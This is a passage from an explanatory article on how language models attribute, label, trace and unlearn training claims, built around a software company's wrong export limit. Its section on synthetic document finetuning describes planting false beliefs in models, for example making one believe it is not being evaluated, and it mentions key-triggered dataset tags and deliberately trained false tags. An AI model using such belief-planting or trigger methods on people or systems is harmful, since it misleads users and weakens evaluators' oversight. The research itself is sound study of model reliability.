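| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More repetition nearly tripled the score on whole documents but slightly lowered it in the last row, which is closest to actual use. Even with training in both directions, the score fell from 95.2% to 54.2%. Part of that drop comes from wrong answers, because a model that has just given the wrong export limit will have trouble finding the page with the right one.

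The 54.2% is much higher than the earlier precision of 24.4% on the same kind of document. The models in this test had only about 9 million tokens of original text to learn, compared with 390 million for the earlier result. The amount of practice text may also have differed, so the size of the collection may not be the only cause of the gap. Even so, results from a few thousand documents may not hold for everything a company has ever written.

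The narrow training also made the models much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. After further tuning, they answered 50.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 56% for the original model. A version trained without titles declined by nearly the same amount, so the titles weren't the main cause.

### When a wrong citation names a real document

Both groups of researchers restricted their models to a list of identifiers. At each step, the software allows only tokens that continue an identifier on the list, so the model can't invent one. This prevents the best-known kind of false citation, the invented paper, but the mistakes that remain are harder to catch, because a reader who looks up a wrong title from the list will find a real document, which may even be about the right subject, instead of discovering that the paper doesn't exist.

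In one example from Huang and colleagues, the model answers a question about digital access in Boston and cites "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure". The title sounds relevant, but the document doesn't support the answer. In another, the model gives a reasonable explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but repeatedly cites a document about the far right in Canada.

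The restriction can also make the model cite a document when none supports its answer. After every answer, Khalifa and colleagues' software adds the marker that begins an identifier, so the model has to complete one. A customer who asked about a product that none of the documents mention would still get the name of a real document. Developers should include "no known source" among the choices and tune the model on questions where that is the correct choice.

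Software should also open the named document and check that it contains the claim. This check would catch the Boston error and show that some citations are better than their scores suggest. In 7% of the cases Huang and colleagues examined, the model cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the one the test expected.

### Naming a dataset

Identifying the collection a claim came from is easier than identifying the document, and is sometimes enough. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion weights on five datasets, including medical conversations and facts about invented authors. Each training example appeared both as an ordinary question and answer and in a version with a special key at the start and a tag for the dataset at the end. The aim was for the finished model to add the tag only when a developer supplied the key.

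The models named the right dataset about 96% of the time. But a separate classifier with only a billion weights, trained on the same examples, was right about 98% of the time. The classifier had no access to the main model's weights, so it can only have recognised what each dataset's material looks like, and DebugLM may be doing much the same.

Mo and colleagues found similar evidence when they asked questions that needed facts from two sources, counting a success if both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts. Both models succeeded more than 99% of the time but answered only 30% and 21% of the questions correctly. Evidently they could identify the relevant sources without being able to use their contents. However, when the answer was a single letter, methods that compare the answer's wording with the training text failed. DebugLM kept working, though it could still have recognised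 the topic from the question.

A developer can also use a tag to block a dataset. With the tag in the prompt, the models refused nearly every question about that dataset and almost none about the others. If the company had tagged its customer chats separately, it could stop the assistant from using them in answers while it investigated a problem. The block would also withhold the true claims in the chats, and the false ones would remain in the weights. Mo and colleagues haven't tested the method on millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that somebody could deliberately train a model to produce false tags.

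### When the sources disagree

The export limit is a harder problem because the training documents contradict each other. The tests of source-aware training and *Cite Pretrain* don't cover this case. Other researchers have studied disagreement, but mostly among sources in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), for example, gave 13 models conflicting claims about invented people, places and products to test which kinds of source they preferred.

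*Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) tested which source a Qwen model follows when its sources conflict. The researchers selected facts that the model already knew, then put one false version in the prompt and a different false version in an add-on module that changes how the model behaves. The answer matched the prompt in 57% of cases, the module in 27%, the original weights in 9% and none of them in 7%. The researchers didn't ask the model to name the source of its answer.

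Researchers have trained models to name their sources when the information is in the prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?*, the trained models had to report which of two conflicting pieces of information had influenced an answer. Their accuracy was between 74% and 82%, but the Qwen models acknowledged the influence of another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of cases.

Training a model to name its sources requires examples where the true influence is known. For information in a prompt, a researcher can remove one piece and run the model again. For a training document, the equivalent is to retrain the model without it, which takes far too much compute to do for every example. Identifier training instead uses a document that supports the answer. If the January page gives 1,000 and two other documents give 500, this doesn't teach the model which of those two it actually learned 500 from.

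### What a named source can do in a repair

On 12 March, the engineer asks the model for the export limit. It answers 500 and names the server response of 5 March as its source. This is useful because the engineer can inspect that document. But the model may have learned the figure mainly from the customer's chat and named the server response because its title fits a question about limits.

Checking that the server response contains the figure wouldn't settle this. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that such checks on citations to retrieved text were no better than chance at spotting claims that came from the model's weights, because a model that answers from memory tends to choose a citation that agrees with its answer. Proving what caused an answer requires other methods, such as estimating the influence of individual training documents.

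An engineer can get a second list of possible sources by searching from outside the model. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, trained a program to rank the documents most likely to support a model's response. Across nine models that had learned from invented articles, the program placed the right document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search. The ranking is also only evidence of which documents support a response, not which ones caused it, but it doesn't rely on the model's own account.

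The identifier also doesn't show when the claim held or how reliable its source was. A developer can put a date in the title, but the weights won't reflect a retraction made after training. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes training text that carries each document's source, release time and credibility, though a credibility label learned in training also becomes outdated when the rating changes. Using the identifier as a key is safer. The model outputs a document's identifier, and ordinary software looks up the document's current status, dates and reliability in the store. For the server response, the software would find the retraction of 12 March and hold back the answer.

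This depends on accurate citations, because if the model names the wrong document, the lookup returns that document's status. Accuracy was 54.2% in the test with the model's own answers. At that rate, an engineer who searched the log for answers naming the server response could miss nearly half of those that should have named it. A log of the records in each prompt avoids this problem for claims from the store.

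The engineer can also ask the model what it learned from the server response, since training from source to fact includes practice with such questions. The reply may omit some claims and invent others, so it can suggest what to check but can't replace a list of derivation links. The recommended spacing of 7.2 seconds would probably be missing, because the model can work it out from the limit without any training document stating it.

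Titles also create a privacy problem. A support chat's title might include a customer's name, and a model trained to cite it could reveal that name to another customer. A code could be used instead, as in the store's author field, but codes are much harder for models to learn.

An assistant that can search a store usually does better by searching than by relying on its weights. On the invented documents, Huang and colleagues' model answered 31.9% of questions correctly from its weights. A version given documents from a good search engine answered 62.2% correctly, but processed about 130 times as much input per question. When most of the search results came from a weaker engine, that version's accuracy fell to 19.8%, while a model that could use both the documents and its weights reached 36.1%. So for the support assistant, citations from the weights are most useful as a fallback when the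 search fails.

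## Whether a model learns how far to trust a labelled claim

A document's name doesn't show how much the model should have believed it. A developer could try to teach that too, by writing the doubt into the training text. Suppose the software company trains its assistant on the customer's remark in this form:

> Unverified: The export limit is 500 requests an hour.

Later, a customer asks about exports when the prompt contains nothing on the subject. The label could have had any of these effects:

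| Effect of the label | Answer about the export limit | Answer about whether anyone verified it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 500 an hour | A guess |
| Governs belief | Another figure, or "I don't know" | May or may not mention the label |
| Remembered, but doesn't govern belief | 500 an hour | "No, it was unverified" |

A model "believes" a claim here if it answers and acts as though the claim were true. A label that the model remembers without using is easy to miss, because a developer who asks about the label gets the right answer while customers still get the wrong limit. (A label in the prompt is a different case, since the model can read it while answering.)

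### Labels with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a model labels that meant nothing at first and let it learn from the training data which one to trust. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. Definitions then linked aliases to people, as in "Define xyz Cleopatra", but with a random six-character tag instead of the word "Define". One tag marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones.

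They trained a version of the model Pythia with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

1. The model trained on 1,000 definitions with each tag, along with five questions and answers about each alias. The answers always agreed with the reliable definitions, so if xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". They never agreed with the unreliable ones.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, 320 with each tag, without any questions. The tag was now the only clue to whether a definition was right.

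The model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The researchers show the gap in charts without giving a number, and describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The results are averages over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases.

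Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text. This may happen because, after the first stage, learning a reliable definition changes the weights in much the same direction as learning the answers to questions about it. The researchers found that these two changes were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, but they don't consider the explanation conclusive.

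When the tag came after the person's name, the effect disappeared on direct questions and weakened on the others. A model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a label at the end of a sentence comes too late to affect how the model learns the claim before it. "Unverified: the export limit is 500" is probably better than "The export limit is 500 (unverified)".

The effect also depended on how well the tag had predicted the truth. A tag that was right half the time made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, a false definition with that tag influenced the model more than a true definition with the unreliable one. This could hurt the software company because, even if server responses are right 95% of the time, the response from the test machine would have had the same trusted label as the others. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained models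 on questions with a cue that marked the right answer with a set probability. It similarly warns that reliable metadata can silently control a model's behaviour.

The model answered direct questions better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they combined the two training stages into one, the reliable tag did better. The main experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to prefer one label to another, but not that a reliable label works better than an unfamiliar one.

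The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to detect which tag a definition had carried. The classifier failed when the tag came first, as in the main experiment. The tag had affected what the model believed, but the model probably kept no usable record of it. A support assistant trained this way might be less likely to answer 500, but it couldn't explain that the figure came from an unverified remark.

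### Labels that change how much a model learns

Some developers label text when they train a model from scratch, usually with web addresses, to make training more efficient. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much knowledge a model could store for its size when seven-eighths of its training text was junk. The junk greatly reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored, unless it trained for much longer. Adding one special token to the useful text, like putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, recovered a good part of the loss. With the token, a model that saw the useful text 300 times stored about as much as one that saw it 100 times without any junk.

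The paper concludes that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the useful text in that experiment differed from the rest in how often documents covered a subject, not in whether it agreed with other text. The result therefore doesn't show which source a model would rely on if the documentation gave an export limit of 1,000 and a customer said it was 500.

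*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses before ordinary training documents and removed them towards the end of training so the model could work without them. This sped up training by as much as 33%. After training, adding a suitable address to the prompt could also improve answers and reduce harmful output. The model had evidently learned to associate addresses with kinds of text, but these gains don't show whether it gave more weight to one site's claims than another's.

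These gains depend on how detailed the label is. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed metadata, such as a fine-grained quality score, sped up training, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. "Verified" and "unverified" would be coarse labels by that standard. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with metadata could make a model worse at inferring the type of text from a short passage. This may matter for customers' questions, which are usually short and have no label.

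### Claims marked as false

Researchers who plant false beliefs in models have tested warning labels more directly. In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and another model trains on them. Safety researchers use the method to set up tests, for example by making a model believe that nobody is evaluating it.

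In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on synthetic documents to plant 24 false claims, one at a time. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Each claim had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model often used the claim in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in a debate. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much less stable.

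They then added a disclaimer to the top of every document. In one version, they explained that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In a longer version, they also listed the false points, and in another they described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. An export limit of 500 is plausible because nothing in a model's general knowledge rules it out.

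The models could understand the disclaimers. When the researchers showed them a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the models easily identified it as false. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the models failed to use this ability during training or recognised that the claim was false and learned it anyway.

Belief also stayed about the same when the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. These results suggest that a label like "from a forum" may have little effect, at least on a model that hasn't been trained to use it.

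One method did prevent the model from believing the false claims. The researchers trained the model on chats with an instruction that listed the claims and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model did not believe the claims. They suspect that the training changed how the model played a role but not its normal answers. The same instruction in ordinary documents worked only partly. A company that wants to keep a claim out of its assistant's normal answers can instead leave the claim out of the training text.

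*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes pairing each marked falsehood with a correction and using these pairs for 5–10% of the finetuning text. This might work better than a disclaimer, because the model also has a true statement to learn. It can't help with an unresolved claim, such as the customer's figure on 3 March, when nobody knew whether it needed correcting.

### Why a random tag worked and a plain warning didn't

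It is odd that a meaningless tag affected belief when a clear warning in English mostly failed. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Random tags | Written disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
| Practice with the label | 2,000 definitions, with questions that showed which tag to trust | None |
| Distance from label to claim | Directly beside it | At the top of a document of about 500 tokens |
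| Repetition | One definition per alias, repeated 10 times | 40,000 documents per claim in the standard set-up |
| Earlier knowledge | None about the alias | Often contradicted the claim |
| Effect | Small but significant | Little or none on plausible claims |

Model size alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. The effect of the random tags first became noticeable at a billion weights and grew in larger models. But Slocum and colleagues found that larger models, up to 72 billion weights, believed planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. A larger model may be better both at learning how far to trust a label and at absorbing a claim whose label it hasn't learned to use.

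Practice with the label is a more likely explanation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model did better on the "is" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about details such as the person's country. So ordinary English had some effect without practice, but not on questions that required using the claim.

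Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, aimed to increase a model's belief in claims given in its prompt. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on synthetic documents, each preceded by a false claim inside a special tag. They also included true claims, so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. Then they put new claims in the tag and measured how often the model used one without mentioning where it came from. The rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. This shows that a model can learn from many different claims how to treat a tag, and apply this to new ones. It doesn't show that a label seen only in training can control belief, because the tag was in the prompt during the test.

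How often a claim is repeated and how far it sits from its label may matter too, though neither group isolated the effect of distance. Planted beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Each document had one disclaimer at the top and could then state the claim many times without repeating the disclaimer. A developer who generates practice text, for example to teach a model to cite its sources, could cause the same problem by labelling a document once and paraphrasing its claims many times.

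### How to tell whether the model believes a claim

How researchers test a model's belief can change the result. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports that eight models trained on the same dose of false content gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. But in a card game where the choice depended on such answers, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true content.

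The opposite can also happen. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models still said that people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the inflated number of arrests. A test that checked only the number would have missed what the models had learned.

For the export limit, a developer should therefore ask the model what the limit is and, separately, how far apart to space calls. A developer with access to the model's internal activity could also use a probe that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, like the kind *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes.

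### Dates in training text

Developers can also label training text with dates. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method from Dhingra and colleagues (2022), who gave the model a timestamp along with the text during training.

Models also pick up a sense of the date without such labels. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated the "current year" that a model implies through its choice of verb tense. Across 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. In two models, it also shifted between training stages along with the dates in the data. A model could therefore continue to treat "The export limit is 500" as a statement about the present for as long as it is in use.

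A model may not use newer information even when it is stored in its weights. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied cases where a model gave an outdated fact although it had also learned the newer one. Putting a date before the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases, and changing the activity of a single layer switched the answer in 72% to 85%. These cases resemble one where a model stores a claim's label but doesn't use it, except that these models had learned when each fact applied from ordinary text, not from added date labels.

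Software can easily add the date to every customer's question, but the model would still give the outdated answer in a fair share of cases. *TiMoE* (2025) takes a more drastic approach and trains a separate part of the model on each period, so that later text can't affect the parts for earlier periods. That makes it easier to compare what the model learned from different periods, but it requires a special model design.

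### Writing out the server response for training

A model may learn a claim as fact even when the training text labels it as doubtful, so a developer shouldn't rely on a label to make a doubtful claim safe to train on. The software company should use the status field to choose claims before it writes any training text, and leave the customer's remark in the store because the remark is still on probation.

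The store still listed the limit from the server response as accepted on 8 March, so its entry could become the following training text. The text has to include the year, assumed here to be 2026, because the model may still be in use the year after.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Header | Server response, 5 March 2026 |
| Statement | On 5 March 2026, a server response gave the export limit as 500 requests an hour. |
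| Another wording | According to a server response of 5 March 2026, the export limit was 500 requests an hour. |
| Sample question about early March | The answer gives 500 and the date of the response. |
| Sample question about today | The model looks up the current limit in the store. If the store is unavailable, it gives the figure with its date and adds that the limit may have changed. |

The source and date come before the number because a tag at the end had little effect on what the model learned. They appear in every sentence so that no paraphrase states the limit without them. The past tense keeps the text accurate if the company later changes the limit. The first statement remains accurate even after the engineer retracts the limit on 12 March. But the model could still answer 500 when somebody asks for the current limit. The experiments on tags and disclaimers also didn't test this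 wording.

The training software can show the model the header without training it to produce those words. Slocum and colleagues did this with a short prefix and also mixed in ordinary web text, which made the model less likely to mention a planted claim in unrelated answers. Belief in the claim stayed about as strong. The technique can therefore make the assistant less likely to bring up an export limit unprompted, but it can't mark the limit as doubtful.

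The training text leaves out the confidence of 76%, the status, and the spacing of 7.2 seconds because the store can supply current values for all three.

A company that still wants to use labels can test them on a copy of its model. It could invent export limits for 200 made-up products, label half of them "unverified", and train the copy on all of them, repeating each one equally often. If the copy states the labelled and unlabelled limits equally often, and uses them equally often to recommend a spacing between exports, the label isn't affecting what it believes. The company could then ask the copy whether anyone verified each limit, to see whether it remembers the label. With 100 products in each group, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

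## Tracing and removing a claim already learned into the weights

If the model still answers 500 after the retraction of 12 March, the engineer has to find the documents it learned this figure from, then remove the figure from the weights. A model trained to cite its sources could help locate those documents, but most models aren't trained to do this.

Training-data attribution covers the methods that estimate which training examples produced an output. Many of them use influence functions.

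### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how an answer would have changed if the model had trained without a particular document. Instead of retraining the model to find out, it uses a calculation on the finished model:

1. Take the question with the answer "500" and calculate the loss, a number that rises as the model gives the answer a lower probability. Then work out how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. This list, with one number per weight, is the gradient of the answer.
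2. Do the same for a training document, using the model's loss on the document's own text. This gradient shows which way the document pushes each weight in training.
3. Correct for curvature, which describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If it rises sharply for one weight, the other documents hold that weight in place, and a single document can't have moved it far.
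4. Multiply the corrected gradients entry by entry and add up the results. A high total means that the document probably made the answer more likely.

In symbols, with g for a gradient and H for the table of curvatures:

> influence ≈ g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

A made-up model with two weights shows why the correction matters. Suppose the gradient of the answer is (2, 1), and the curvatures are 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

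| Document | Gradient | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales brochure | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 |
| Server response | (0, 2) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

Without the correction, the brochure seems to matter three times as much as the server response. But the brochure affects a weight that the model also uses for nearly every business document, perhaps to handle the grammar of sentences about limits.

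The calculation takes a lot of computing power because real models are large. In a model with 8 billion weights, the gradient of a single document has 8 billion entries. The full table of curvatures covers every pair of weights, so it has 64 quintillion entries. Practical methods shrink the gradients and approximate the curvature.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced facts in a model with 8 billion weights to passages in its training text, searching all 365 million of them. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index of gradients still took up 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, a company that had trained on 10,000 documents of its own would need less than 3 gigabytes. It would have to recalculate the index after each training run, because the gradients depend on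 the weights. The index also wouldn't cover what the base model had learned before the company trained it.

### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

Chang and colleagues compared their influence method, TrackStar, with two ordinary searches on 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. One was BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. To measure a passage's influence, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

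| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, search by words | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko, search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The searches were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points and TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90, so the difference wasn't only due to the searches sometimes picking the wrong text.

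Some of the influential passages seem to have helped the model guess. It correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage for that answer was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. A passage giving a Dutch poet's birthplace as Amsterdam ranked first for a question about his native language. Others were noise, like the comics podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac began.

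The extra training step measures what a model gains from rereading a passage, but the engineer wants to know what the model originally learned from it. A model may gain little from rereading a passage it has already learned well, even if that passage taught it the fact. The measurement may therefore explain part of the gap between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the model. The gap also narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

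Chang and colleagues traced the model's answers to the 1,592 questions it got wrong. They found a passage stating the model's answer for only 28.5% of them, and many of those answers weren't really mistakes, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". The rest often seemed to be guesses based on partial information. Likewise, if a wrong export limit came from a page about imports, an engineer tracing it may find no document that states it, and so have no source to withdraw.

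### Searching the training text for the model's words

An engineer who has the training text can also search it for the exact words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training text is public. For one of these models, the search covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The software sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, like entries in a dictionary. It then needs only one lookup to find the longest match starting at a given point in an answer. It keeps the matches with the longest and rarest wording, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25. The slowest part takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

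Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily a cause of the answer, or even evidence for it. The words "500 requests an hour" could appear in the manuals of dozens of unrelated products. The model may have learned the limit from a sentence with different wording, which the search would miss. A model can even reproduce text that it never trained on. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) gave a model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents absent from its training text. It completed 0.1% of them almost exactly, apparently because the openings left little choice about what came next.

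The search also works less well when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, the search scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. A match is much stronger evidence when the content is unique, like the invented limit of 437 in a retraction test.

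### Why repetition makes tracing harder

A company that wants its model to learn the export limit will state it many times in different words. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that this repetition makes the documents harder to trace. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact.

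An influence method from *TRAK* (2023) found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. TRAK found almost none of the right documents when the test also included documents that resembled the question but described a different function.

Part of the problem is that these methods average over a whole document, although only a few tokens contain the fact. The usual loss makes this worse because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose the model has learned the limit so well that, when it reads the server response, it gives "500" a probability of 99% and an unimportant word 30%. The factors are 0.01 and 0.7, so the unimportant word gets 70 times the weight of the number the engineer is trying to trace.

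Yu and colleagues removed this factor by using a different loss, based on the odds of each token, and then counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows the share of the right documents that a simple influence method found in one test with 50 documents per fact:

| Tokens counted | Usual loss | Loss based on odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 35% |
| Ten highest-scoring | 30% | 100% |

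Across six methods, the two changes together raised the average share by 35 to 72 percentage points. The perfect score came from invented facts with one-token answers, so a test on real text is more informative. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from a collection of Wikipedia summaries, retrained a model, and measured how much its accuracy fell. With the usual loss, accuracy fell by 8% when TRAK ranked the documents and by 30% when EK-FAC did. The new loss increased the drop to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it to 46% for EK-FAC. That is a big improvement, but the retrained model probably still had much of the knowledge.

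BM25 did well throughout the tests with invented facts because the function names were distinctive. The engineer should therefore start with a word search of the company's own training text, which takes seconds, and then use an influence method to look for documents the search misses.

Retraining without the suspected documents is the most convincing check, but it can take a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 hours of processor time for it. Skipping the check is risky because, according to studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), influence scores can be a poor guide to the effect of actually removing or reweighting documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that people could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A company that expects disputes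 over the source of an answer should choose its method before it sees the results.

### Retraining part of a model

The surest way to remove a claim is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses this as its standard, requiring that the model left after a removal be one that training without the document could just as well have produced.

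The SISA method reduces the retraining needed to remove a document by dividing the training data into separate parts, or shards. A separate model trains on each shard, and the models vote on the answer. Removing a document affects only the model that trained on its shard. Each model learns its shard in slices, and the software saves the weights before each slice, so retraining can restart from the weights saved before the slice that contains the unwanted document.

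The saving depends on how many shards contain the claim. If K documents are spread at random over S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is:

> S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

With 20 shards, the cost rises quickly:

| Documents that state the claim | Shards to retrain | Share of a full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Twenty documents isn't many, since the company could easily have written 20 paraphrases of the server response alone. So it should divide the data by source, putting the server response in the same shard as every paraphrase and sample question based on it. Then a retraction affects one shard, however often the text repeats the claim. If the company had also trained on the customer's remark, the remark's shard could stay unchanged, because the engineer is retracting only the server response.

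Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the data most likely to need removal. The company could put its least reliable sources into small shards that take little compute to retrain.

SISA was tested on classification tasks, with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On purchase records, eight removals took less than a quarter of the time of full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 39 removals were only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each kind. On another set of images, with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss, to about four points. The support assistant also starts from a trained model, but there is no reason to expect the same figures for text.

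When the shards are divided by source, one shard may hold everything about exports, and the 19 models that weren't trained on the limit can outvote the one that was. An assistant whose knowledge is divided this way needs some way to pick the right part for each question. Voting also works better for choosing between fixed labels than for other kinds of output. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) needed new ways of combining the models for most of its tasks, such as adding up their results.

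### A module for each source

FlexOlmo keeps what it learns from each owner's dataset in a separate component that can be removed later. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and a router selects which of them process each token. Each dataset owner copies a shared public model and trains one new expert on their data, while the public expert stays frozen. The new experts learn to work alongside the public one, so the developer can later combine them without training them together. Removing an expert removes the influence of its data, because no other expert has trained on it.

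Shi and colleagues compared the quality of this design with that of ordinary joint training, using public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, with an expert for each dataset | 47.8 |
| Joint training on everything, same computing | 46.3 |
| Joint training on everything, twice the computing | 51.5 |

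Making datasets removable therefore lowered the score by 3.7 points compared with the best joint model, but didn't lower it compared with the joint model that had the same training budget. It also increased the computing needed to produce answers. A later version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much to run as an ordinary model built from the same starting point.

When Shi and colleagues removed the expert for news, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. They didn't test whether the model lost particular facts. The public text could state some of the same facts, and removing the news expert wouldn't affect what the model learned from that text.

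A smaller company could instead use adapters, which are small add-on modules for a frozen model. It could train one on server responses, one on documentation and one on support chats. Detaching an adapter restores the model's earlier behaviour exactly, as long as nobody has merged it into the main weights.

Suppose the adapter for server responses contains 2,400 claims, six of them from the test machine. Detaching the adapter removes the six false claims immediately, but the assistant also loses the other 2,394 until the company trains a replacement.

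The company could instead leave the old figure of 500 in the main weights and train an add-on module that supplies the correct limit. In the Qwen experiment with conflicting sources, answers matched the add-on module more often than the original weights. But the module has to correct the answer to every question that depends on the limit, including questions about spacing. The old figure also returns as soon as somebody detaches the module.

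### Storing a fact in a few hundred slots

Memory layers might allow much finer removal. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a model with a table of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. The model reads only a few slots for each token. Training on new text changes only the slots that the model reads often for that text but rarely for ordinary web text, so a slot that helps with grammar, for example, stays unchanged.

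The researchers taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 quiz facts, one after another, and then tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained an adapter on the same facts and 89% when they trained all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and also found little forgetting.

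A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, and changing as few as 25 was enough for the model to answer some questions. This suggests that saving the slots' old contents before training and restoring them afterwards would be a simple way to retract a fact. At 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, the saved contents would take about 2 megabytes per fact.

Lin and colleagues didn't test this, and putting the old contents back would damage whatever the model had learned since. If each fact changed 500 slots at random, about 39% of the first fact's slots would have changed again after 999 more facts. Facts about similar subjects probably share more slots. It would be safer to return to the weights saved before the retracted fact and train again on everything that came after it, as SISA does with its slices.

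The approaches differ in what they can withdraw and what they cost:

| Approach | What it withdraws | Work after a retraction | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Any document | A whole training run | None |
| 20 shards, divided by source | Any document | Retrain one shard | Under 2 points on purchases, over 19 on ImageNet |
| One expert per source | A source at once, or a document after retraining | Detach the expert, then retrain it | 3.7 points against the best joint training |
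| One adapter per source | The same | Detach the adapter, then retrain it | Score on other questions fell by 71% with an adapter trained on one fact at a time |
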